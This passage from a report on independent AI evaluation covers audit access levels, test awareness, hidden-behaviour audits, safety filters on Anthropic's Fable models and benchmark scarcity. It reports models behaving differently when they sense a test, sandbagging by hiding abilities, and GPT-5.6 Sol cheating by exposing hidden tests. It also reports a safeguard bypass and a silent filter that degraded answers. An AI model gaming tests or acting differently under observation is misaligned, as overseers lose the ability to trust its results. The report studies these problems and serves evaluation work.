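| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models, training data, authority to examine any decision | Several years | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring or collusion |
| AAL-4 | All of this, plus checks on hardware and inspections at short notice | Continuous | Methods of evasion that nobody had thought of |

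Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but stress that these figures are very uncertain. When they wrote in January 2026, some recent assessments had reached AAL-1. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest.

All three groups hold that deeper access supports firmer conclusions but carries greater security risks, and they want evaluators to have documents as well as the model. They disagree about what each level includes. AAL-1 includes logits in black-box access, while the other two frameworks treat them as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues include raw chain of thought in AL1, but Hurel and colleagues, who use the same labels, put it in AL2. A contract that promised "AL1 access" could therefore leave open whether the evaluator will see the model's reasoning,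 and without that reasoning the o3 result would have looked like a lack of knowledge.

Each framework also has gaps. Charnock and colleagues include some activations in their definition of grey-box access but leave them out of AL2, so it is unclear at which level an evaluator could run a probe. They also say AL1 is too short for rerunning tests, but give it the same minimum of 20 business days as AL2. Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and attach no probabilities to them. Their matrix has no separate row for querying a helpful-only model, although this is much more dangerous than querying the public version. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, but do not settle when a company would need AAL-3 or AAL-4.

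### Apollo Research's argument for white-box access

In May 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, made a more pointed demand. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) concerns tests for loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only by making extreme sacrifices, or never.

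The argument assumes that models can recognise tests, which developers' own reports support. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark included speculation that they were being tested.

The next premise is that **recognising a test changes what a model does**. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing o3's reasoning. Removing passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers edited the reasoning directly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation would be, though it concerns one model. Anthropic similarly saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour when it suppressed internal representations of being tested in Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

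Apollo Research argues that a model can recognise a test without writing it down. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. In separate, more recent work, Anthropic used a technique that translates activations into sentences and found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute had similar results. According to O'Brien, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations correctly 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. These figures need some caution because a model that can spot a test does not necessarily act on it, and a probe may respond to an artificial-sounding prompt rather than to a belief about being tested.

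Apollo Research concludes from this that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result. Taken literally, this conclusion goes beyond the evidence, since the highest rate of unspoken awareness that Apollo Research cites is 16% and the changes in o3's behaviour were 6 and 11 percentage points. It is a reasonable precaution in tests of deception, because an evaluator without access to internals can't tell which results are affected. It is less compelling for ordinary capability scores, which awareness distorts mainly if the model also underperforms on purpose.

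The argument has two remaining premises. The first is that deeper access can counter the problem, and Apollo Research points to Anthropic's probes and steering as support. The second is that developers can grant this access without losing their secrets. Apollo Research proposes isolated testing environments for this but leaves the technical details to future research, which makes this the least developed step.

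Apollo Research asks for a mixture of shallow and deep access: raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with reduced safeguards, all relevant tools, and intermediate activations. Charnock and colleagues would classify the first three as black-box or grey-box. The o3 experiment required control over the text of the model's reasoning but no access to its activations. Apollo Research also wants "steerable endpoints", connections through which outsiders could use a developer's own method of suppressing test awareness.

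Apollo Research's last demand is that outside evaluators get access equivalent to whatever the developer's own team used, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. This is probably the strongest part of its case, because it doesn't depend on how common test awareness is. If a developer supports a safety claim with steering experiments, nobody else can repeat them without the same access. Apollo does have a stake in the outcome, since it tests models for the developers whose terms it wants to change.

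### Comparing shallower and deeper access

Experiments that compare how much evaluators find with different tools only partly support the case for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in copies of the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They used two methods to implant each behaviour and two to train the models not to confess, which produced 56 models. An investigator program running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of model and tools.

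The investigator identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone. The most successful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format, and used a second language model to write many varied openings. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the second model to write prompts, none of the three tools beat ordinary chat, so the gain came from having many different prompts.

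White-box tools did less well, and helped most on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. Five white-box tools averaged 46.9% success on these models, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat and 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models that had learned from demonstrations, the white-box average was about the same as for chat. One form of steering, meant to make the models more honest, cut overall success to 22.3%.

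This is good evidence that an evaluator should exhaust quicker methods before spending scarce time on internals. It is weaker evidence about what a more skilled investigator could achieve with white-box access, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often neglected a tool or failed to turn useful evidence into a correct guess. The most successful "black-box" tools also need control over the exact format of the input, which a normal chat service does not offer. And planted behaviours in a 70-billion-parameter model may be easier to bring out by prompting than anything a flagship model would conceal on its own.

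*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) compares what evaluators can find with and without permission to train a model. A red team built models that hid their abilities by imitating weaker ones, and a blue team had to decide which of five models were doing so. The blue team classified one model correctly at first and two once it could train them, but with only five models that improvement means very little. Training on a single correct demonstration from the same kind of task restored full performance in every model that was hiding its abilities. Training was less reliable for detecting concealment, because models that hide nothing can also improve a lot after training. An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to know whether it was hiding anything.

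Deeper access can also help an evaluator work out what to test for. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering often revealed substantial bias in models' predictions where a standard black-box test showed little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias. Black-box access was therefore sufficient in principle to find the bias, but the original test was not suited to detecting it.

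### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum says that assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary, and that developers should protect training data and model weights. It also wants assessors to prove that they can handle sensitive material before they receive any. Hurel and colleagues give a more detailed picture of the dangers. These are their ratings for four kinds of access:

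| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of how it was built | Bypassing of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Reading its internals | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing its internals | Medium | Not applicable | High | Medium |
| Training data | Not applicable | High | Low | High |

**Theft of weights** is the most serious loss, because a thief can run the model without the developer's filters. After Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, the complete model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators seldom need a copy of the weights. A developer can let them run white-box tools through an API while the weights stay on its own servers, or invite them to work on site. Either arrangement removes the most obvious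 route to a leak, but researchers have shown that activations and gradients can help an attacker reconstruct parts of a model.

**Copying by rivals** can happen without internal access. In distillation, a competitor trains a model on another model's answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through OpenAI's ordinary API. An evaluator who receives the same answers as any paying customer adds little to that risk. Access to token probabilities adds more risk because they can reveal details such as a model's size, and the raw chain of thought may give a rival more to train on than final answers do. Hurel and colleagues propose reviewing evaluators' queries and forbidding distillation by contract.

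Developers also worry about trade secrets. Details of the data and training methods could help a competitor build a similar model, and evaluators who serve several companies might unintentionally carry know-how between them. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers. In mergers, "clean teams" read documents that the people making commercial decisions aren't allowed to see, and an AI audit could divide its work in the same way. The comparison is fair for documents but weaker for a list of a model's unfixed vulnerabilities, which an attacker could use as soon as it leaked.

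Misuse is the main objection to removing safeguards. A dishonest evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and an intruder with a stolen password could do the same. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting evaluators, logging their sessions and making their credentials expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think developers can probably manage the risks with such measures. They concede, however, that the measures take staff time that developers may not have.

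Most of the incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite involved customers, employees or criminals rather than evaluators, and they acknowledge that some of the threats they describe are hypothetical. The size of the risk is hard to judge from this evidence, because few evaluators have had deep access and companies disclose few incidents.

A secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip, can reduce the conflict by letting an evaluator's private test run on a developer's private model without either side seeing the other's material. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems not in commercial use.

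## When the public API does not deliver the flagship model

Most independent evaluators have no special agreement with a developer, so they test whatever the public API offers, which sometimes does not include the flagship model. The developer may have withheld the model from the public, put it behind filters that refuse prompts or pass them to a weaker model, or withdrawn it after release. Anthropic did all three with its Mythos generation of models between April and June 2026.

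### Restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyberdefenders and companies that maintain critical software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It has since added about 150 organisations to the programme, but it has also restricted the later Mythos models. Security teams and life scientists can apply for the current model, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes no separate route for people who want to test it.

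Other developers restrict releases for shorter periods. In June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Google gave selected security firms access to Gemini 4 Carbon thirteen days before everyone else.

While access to a model is restricted, outsiders can't check the developer's scores for it. Anthropic reports a score of 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and lists 61% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber. Most of the other OpenAI results in the same comparison are for a different model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic notes that each company's score on this test comes from different tasks, so readers can't treat the 15-point gap as a difference in ability. An evaluator with an ordinary account can't rerun the test on Mythos 5.2 to check whether the models differ.

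### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, alongside the restricted Mythos 5, which had the same weights. Fable also had safety classifiers for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier AI. Fable did not answer flagged requests, and what happened next depended on how the user accessed the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the general rules, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, adds how they worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

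| Route to the model | Response to a flagged request | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps | Claude Opus 4.8 answered | A notice naming the model |
| API, default setting | Nobody answered | A refusal with its category |
| API, with optional fallback switched on | A designated weaker model, such as Opus 4.8, answered | A record of the switch in the response |
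| Claude Code | Opus 4.8 answered automatically | An entry in a separate log, with no sign in the answer itself |

The same flagged question could therefore count as a failure when tested through the API and as a success when tested through Claude Code. Testers who used Claude Code had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

On long tasks, a filter may trigger after the model has started work. LatchBio, which makes biology benchmarks, found that on most of them, the majority of refusals by the later Fable 5.1 came after the model had begun its analysis. In the median case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Another model may then finish the work that the first one planned, in which case the score does not measure either model alone.

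### How testers scored blocked prompts

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release with the fallback to Opus 4.8 switched on, and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable's score. The fallback occurred on about 8% of tasks in Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Fable scored 53% on that exam, more than 7 points above Opus 4.8.

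The blended score probably understates the difference between the two models. On the blocked 9% of questions, Opus 4.8 is compared with itself, so there should be no gap on average. The whole 7-point lead must then come from the other 91%, where it would be about 7.7 points. Blocking more questions would bring the flagship's blended score closer to the fallback's.

In one extreme case, Fable 5's fallback rate was 100% on the coding benchmark ProgramBench. BestHub's *How Fable 5 Refused All 200 Questions Yet Still Ranked First*, a reposted news article that should be read with some caution, reports that Fable topped the ranking. If so, a score produced entirely by Opus 4.8 was listed under Fable's name.

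Vals AI also used the fallback. Its *Claude Fable 5* (2026) explains that the API refused many requests, especially in biology and cybersecurity. The company published a second set of scores that counted each refusal as a failure. This lowered Fable's overall index score only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable's score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from 2nd to 94th.

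Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of them. The paper separated the tasks that Fable handled alone from those that Opus 4.8 took over. On the tasks Fable handled alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. This comparison is fairer than most because all three models face the same tasks, but it covers only subjects that Anthropic's filters do not block.

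*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable's pass rate was 17.6% on the diverted tasks and that its combined rate was 22.0%. These figures are not quite consistent with Opus 4.8 having taken over 35% of tasks, which would give a combined rate of about 21.0%. A combined rate of 22.0% implies that Opus 4.8 took over only about 15%, so the 35% figure may be based on a different way of counting refusals.

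### What the two tallies reveal about the model

An evaluator with both tallies can bound the score the flagship would have had without filters. If the flagship answered a share *R* of the questions correctly by itself and the filters blocked a share *b*, that score would be between *R* (if the flagship failed every blocked question) and *R* + *b* (if it answered them all correctly).

The score with fallback, *F*, is *R* plus the blocked questions that the weaker model got right, so *F* − *R* cannot exceed *b*. On GPQA Diamond, *F* − *R* is 93.18 − 55.56 = 37.62 points. If both scores come from one run, as the description suggests, the filters blocked at least 37.6% of the questions. They blocked at most 44.4%, because Fable itself answered 55.56% correctly. Its unfiltered score could therefore be anywhere from 55.6% to an upper limit between 93.2% and 100%. The 1.94-point margin that Vals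 AI gives for the 93.18% does not include this uncertainty.

Fable's 94th place is a poor measure of its grasp of science. If the filters blocked 37.6% of the questions, Fable got 89% of the rest right. If they blocked more, its accuracy on the rest was even higher. However, Fable may not be as accurate on the blocked questions, because the filters block questions by subject.

The range narrows considerably if we assume that Fable is at least as good as Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions. Its unfiltered score would then be at least 93.18%. This assumption is plausible for a stronger model from the same company, but the test provides no evidence for it.

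Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the number of affected tasks for two benchmarks, so *b* can be calculated exactly. Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests command-line work, and SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.

| Benchmark and model | Share blocked | Score with fallback | Refusals counted as failures | Possible unfiltered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
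| GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | 37.6% to 44.4% | 93.18% | 55.56% | 55.6% to at least 93.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | 8.6% (23 of 267) | 85.02% | 79.03% | 79.0% to 87.6% |
| SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 | 74.4% (195 of 262) | 22.90% | 10.69% | 10.7% to 85.1% |

The SRE Bench result is far less certain than the GPQA one, even though its two tallies are only 12 points apart. Fallback models helped with 195 tasks, and only 32 of those ended in success. Counting the 32 therefore barely raised the score, but the test shows almost nothing about how Fable 5.1 would have done on the 195. The gap between tallies can be small because the filters rarely blocked tasks, or because they blocked many and the fallback models failed too. Evaluators need a count of the blocked tasks to tell which happened.

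### Measuring the model or the product

How to count a refusal depends on who will use the score. A company choosing a model for its software needs a score that counts refusals as failures if it will use the API's default settings, or the blended score if it will switch on the fallback. Someone assessing how much harm the model could do needs the unfiltered score.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* argues that testing Fable with or without its filters doesn't settle how good it is, because the public can't use the unfiltered model and a filtered score can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts the filters. Testers can manage filter changes by dating their results and repeating the tests. The public's lack of access to the unfiltered model matters only to readers who want to know about the product. Anthropic reports results for Mythos 5 in some tests and Fable 5 in others, and labels which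 one it used.

The most useful practice for an outside tester is probably to publish both tallies along with the number of blocked tasks, as Vals AI did for parts of its Fable 5.1 evaluation. This takes little extra work because both tallies can come from one run. However, the tester must be willing to use the model, and ARC Prize declined to run its private questions on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's new data-retention rule.

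### Why Anthropic filtered so broadly

Anthropic defends the filters by arguing that many security and biology requests are useful to professionals but dangerous in other hands, and that a classifier cannot reliably identify who is asking. It also expected determined attackers, since a working cyberattack can be worth a lot of money. It therefore set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the filter may then reach only harmless material inside that margin.

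The biology filter was especially wide, covering most requests about biology and chemistry. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new biological or chemical weapons, but said this judgment was much less clear than for earlier models. The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the three teams with general biologists outperformed all three teams with plant specialists. This suggests that the model had removed much of the specialists' usual advantage, though it does not show that the generalists were better, since equally good teams would produce the same result by chance one time in five. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model.

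Another reason, Anthropic wrote, was that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even with overly broad filters that it would narrow later. At launch it said that the filters stepped in on fewer than 5% of sessions. The rates are much higher on some benchmarks because those tests contain far more advanced science and security than ordinary use does, so the average customer's experience is a poor guide to an evaluator's.

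These are good reasons to keep the unfiltered model from the general public, but weaker reasons to keep it from evaluators Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic gives some outside testers versions with fewer safeguards.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Fable 5 was on the market for three days. On Friday 12 June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign national, including those in the United States and those on Anthropic's staff. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

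The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow. In its own tests, several weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests are right, the episode revealed a weakness in Fable's safeguards but no dangerous ability unique to Fable. The government's case is harder to assess because the order gave no details of the security concern.

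Mythos 5 returned to some US organisations after government approval on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the suspension. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. According to Sobhan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions. Evaluators who rely on a commercial API therefore have no guarantee that a model will still be available when they want to repeat a test.

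Fable also behaved differently after it returned. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, and acknowledged that it would also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Mercor, which runs benchmarks of professional work, retested the model and published the results in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*.

| Test | June version | July version |
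|---|---|---|
| APEX-SWE, integration tasks | 61.33% | 59.33% |
| APEX-SWE, observability tasks (debugging from system records) | 69.67% | 50.33% |
| APEX-Agents, professional services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Mercor attributes the lower coding score to the new classifier. The results support this, since nearly all of the loss was in debugging, which Anthropic had said would suffer, and scores on the other professional work barely changed. A count of rerouted tasks would strengthen the case. Either way, a Fable 5 score from June does not measure the product that customers could buy in July under the same name.

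### What later models changed

According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, another article from The Batch, Anthropic's next large release, Claude Opus 5, addressed some of the complaints about Fable but not all. Testers of Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September, disagreed about how far its filters had loosened. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 three times on each of 21 programming tasks. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, and they noted that it now did security work. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology or cybersecurity, and LatchBio found that the filters blocked harmless biological questions as well as dangerous ones. These findings are compatible, because routine web programming involves the filtered subjects much less often than a biology benchmark does.

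The filters' effect remains uneven in the current generation, according to Anthropic's own figures. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line, Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% with its filters on and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, a gap Anthropic attributes to the filters. For protein design and the two cybersecurity tests, Anthropic gives only Mythos 5.2's score, so customers cannot tell from the comparison how Fable 5.2 would perform. Anthropic has widened its verification programme for security teams to include Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which gives some professionals a legitimate way round the filters.

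### Silent changes behind a model's name

A fallback that leaves a record is inconvenient, but an evaluator can account for it. A hidden change is worse. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard against frontier AI development that limited the model's effectiveness at such work without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic. After criticism, Anthropic changed course within days, and flagged requests now visibly fall back to an Opus model.

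A general test would probably have missed the hidden version. The safeguard triggered on 0.03% of ordinary traffic, so an evaluator sending typical prompts would have needed about 10,000 of them for a 95% chance of triggering it even once, and would then have seen only a somewhat worse answer. A benchmark of AI research would have triggered it far more often, and evaluators might have wrongly concluded that Fable was bad at AI research. That error could be serious, because governments and developers watch this ability for signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

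Users often suspect that a provider has quietly replaced a model with a weaker one. In June, some thought Claude Opus 4.8 had deteriorated. *Claude Opus 4.8がnerfされた可能性の検証v2*, a Japanese user's blog post, found too little evidence to conclude that Anthropic had swapped the weights. The post notes that much else can change while the model's identifier stays the same, such as the chat app's system prompt, the servers' settings, and the way Claude Code manages its tools and memory. A user who notices worse answers might be unable to tell whether one of these changes or a change of weights caused them.

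Repeated testing can catch some of these changes. AI Stupid Level (2026), a small tracking site, regularly gives models the same coding, reasoning and tool-use tests. It applies the Page-Hinkley test, which adds up how far recent scores fall below their running average and raises an alarm when the total passes a set limit. On 2 December, the site had about 70 days of history for Fable 5.1 and had found no sustained decline. This is modest evidence that Anthropic had not replaced the model with a much weaker one, but it can't rule out changes confined to subjects the tests don't cover.

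### The API and the consumer chat product

Even when the API delivers the right model, most people use a chat app instead, which adds its own system prompt, moderation and web search and may draw on earlier conversations. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for ChatGPT, using 401 questions from two benchmarks, BBQ for social bias and SafetyBench for safety knowledge. They put each question to GPT-5.3 Instant three times through the chat website and three times through the API, with web search off and then on.

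| Accuracy | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The gaps between the API and the website were small. They were not statistically significant on BBQ, but on SafetyBench they were significant and changed direction when search was on. An evaluator who tested only the API without search would have overestimated the website's safety knowledge, and one who tested only the API with search would have underestimated it.

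A model can give different answers to the same question, so some of the differences between the API and the website come from chance. To account for this, Encarnación and colleagues compared disagreement between the two routes with disagreement between repeated runs on one route. For BBQ without search, two API answers disagreed 8.9% of the time, two website answers 10%, and an API answer and a website answer 13%. The route therefore has its own effect, though it is smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. When both routes cited web sources, only 4% of the pages were the same.

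The experiment covered one model and used the website without logging in, so it left out memory and personalisation. In *Testing the Black Box*, Gorijavolu, Madapati and colleagues (2026) tried to include both. They created simulated users to test whether chat products give different health advice to people with different beliefs and backgrounds, and whether the products become more agreeable as a patient pushes back. But they could not find out which details a product takes into account, such as location, cookies or past conversations, and they could not always reset a session to a clean state. Models also changed without traceable version identifiers, which prevented reliable replication.

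The API would have been easier to use, but it may lack the features that could make the advice vary. To test the website at scale, Encarnación and colleagues used automated browsers, rotating internet addresses and delays between requests. Gorijavolu and colleagues warn that terms of service often restrict large-scale automated testing, and that a company may respond by closing accounts, blocking addresses or suing. They want developers to publish version identifiers, disclose which personal signals can affect health answers, and offer researchers a safe harbour for testing the consumer product.

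## Why hard tests are scarce and kept secret

An evaluator with access to a flagship model still needs tasks that the model sometimes fails. Such tasks are scarce because skilled people need a long time to write and check them, and a task loses much of its value once a developer has seen it.

### Writing and checking long tasks

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve relating success to length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Every task therefore needs a clear description, a working computer environment, a program that marks the result, and a figure for how long a person takes.

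METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January 2026 from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the rest. Having three people attempt each of the 31 tasks would take at least 744 person-hours, even if nobody failed. Estimating saves that time but adds error in the range where flagship models are measured. If the long tasks take half as long as METR estimates, a strong model's time horizon could be overstated by up to a factor of two.

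Checking the tasks takes further work. During the same update, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and changed the definitions of 40 more, generally because a description was confusing, a model could easily cheat, or the scoring program had errors. These 55 tasks made up almost a third of a suite that METR had already used for published results.

Human baselines are cheaper when ordinary people can do the tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), 2 to 10 members of the public attempted each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3, and each puzzle in the final set was solved by at least two people.

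Evaluators have to buy the material for some hacking tests. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, describes a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. Models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws, known as zero-days. Canal said information about a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

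At those prices, 100 flaws would cost $5 million to $10 million. A test as large as Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery, which uses 1,829 publicly known flaws, would cost $91 million to $183 million. These totals are based on one tester's price range, and a test-maker could save money by finding flaws itself. One AI company told Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws. The evaluator would then not need to buy any, but it would not know how many there were to find, so it could not calculate what share the model had missed.

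### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its enlarged suite and obtained three very different results. METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, Sol put code into its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The time horizon depends on how METR counts these attempts:

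| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not reported |

Most of the information about a model this strong comes from a few long tasks. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of those tasks, so the interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

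It nevertheless concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research. It based this partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. An evaluator whose own test is too easy to measure a model's full ability may thus have to rely on the developer's figures, which independent testing is supposed to check.

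More long tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but they would not settle how to count cheating. METR would need tasks that are harder to exploit, and those require even more checking. The model being tested must also be unable to access the hidden answers.

### Does the shortage come from a lack of experts?

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the shortage of hard tests will worsen as models improve. They treat a benchmark score *s* as a noisy signal of a model's true quality *q*:

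*s* = *q* + ξ + ε/*B*

Here ξ is systematic bias, for example from contamination, ε is random error, and *B* is the benchmark's validity. The variance of the random part is σ²/*B*², where σ² is the variance of ε, so halving the validity quadruples it. Validity is a sum over the benchmark's items:

*B* = Σⱼ ωⱼ φ(θⱼ − *c*)(1 − *z*ⱼ)

In this formula, *c* is the ability of the best models, θⱼ is the difficulty of item *j*, and ωⱼ is its weight. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal, much like item information in the Rasch model. The exposure *z*ⱼ runs from 0 for a fresh item to 1 for one that developers or models can fully predict. A fixed benchmark therefore loses validity as the ability of models exceeds the difficulty of its items and as the items become known.

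Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a test item rises more and more steeply with its difficulty, because few people combine deep knowledge of a field with an understanding of how AI systems fail. They add that a test-maker captures only a share of the public benefit of a good test and stops investing once its own return no longer covers the cost. If that share is one fifth, the test-maker stops when another dollar would still bring five dollars of public benefit. Companies that need tests then build their own, and outsiders may never get to use them. Cisco, for instance, told Axios that it had developed an internal benchmark for its new security models because it had no better way to measure them.

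The claim that tests wear out has good support. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78% in early July 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% later that month, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% at the start of September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The evidence on cost is much weaker and comes from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. More than 1,000 lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15% to 25% more per hour there than in their main jobs. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest. Harder work therefore pays better, but a comparison of two groups can't show whether cost rises steadily or increasingly steeply with difficulty. The figures also imply that comparable workers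 earn at most 28% more per hour for the hardest tasks, so any steep rise in cost would have to come mainly from extra hours, failed drafts and checking, which the pay data don't include.

Caution is also warranted because the data cover training and evaluation work in general, rather than writing benchmark items specifically, and because micro1 has a commercial interest in the idea that such experts are scarce.

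Test items can be hard for models without testing elite knowledge, because what is hard for a model is not always hard for a person. Ordinary people could solve ARC Prize's puzzles when leading models could not, though designing such puzzles still takes skill.

### FrontierMath and the question of ownership

Esposito and Zhang also warn that companies have an incentive to influence the tests that rank them. Choosing which abilities to test can be enough, even if no scores are altered. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how complicated ownership can become when a developer pays for a test.

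OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch AI said in a January 2025 statement that OpenAI has access to the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of about 50 whose solutions Epoch AI keeps to itself. OpenAI can study most of the test and its competitors can't, so the holdout set is the fairer basis for comparing companies. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained its models on the other problems.

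The problems also contained many mistakes, even though specialists had written them. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems. Tier 4, the hardest part, shrank from 50 problems to 43. When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6% of the corrected set in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. This was about fourteen months after Tier 4 first appeared and about three months after it was corrected. Part of the rise may come from the corrections, because a model cannot get credit for solving a problem whose answer key is wrong.

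ARC Prize also accepts money from AI companies, but on different terms. Its *Official Testing Policy* states that ARC Prize discloses all donors and gives no sponsor privileged access to unpublished questions or control over when results appear.

### Why test-makers hide their questions

Test-makers hide their questions mainly to prevent contamination. ARC Prize therefore scores models on hidden tasks, so that a high score reflects an ability to solve new problems. It divides its tasks into three sets:

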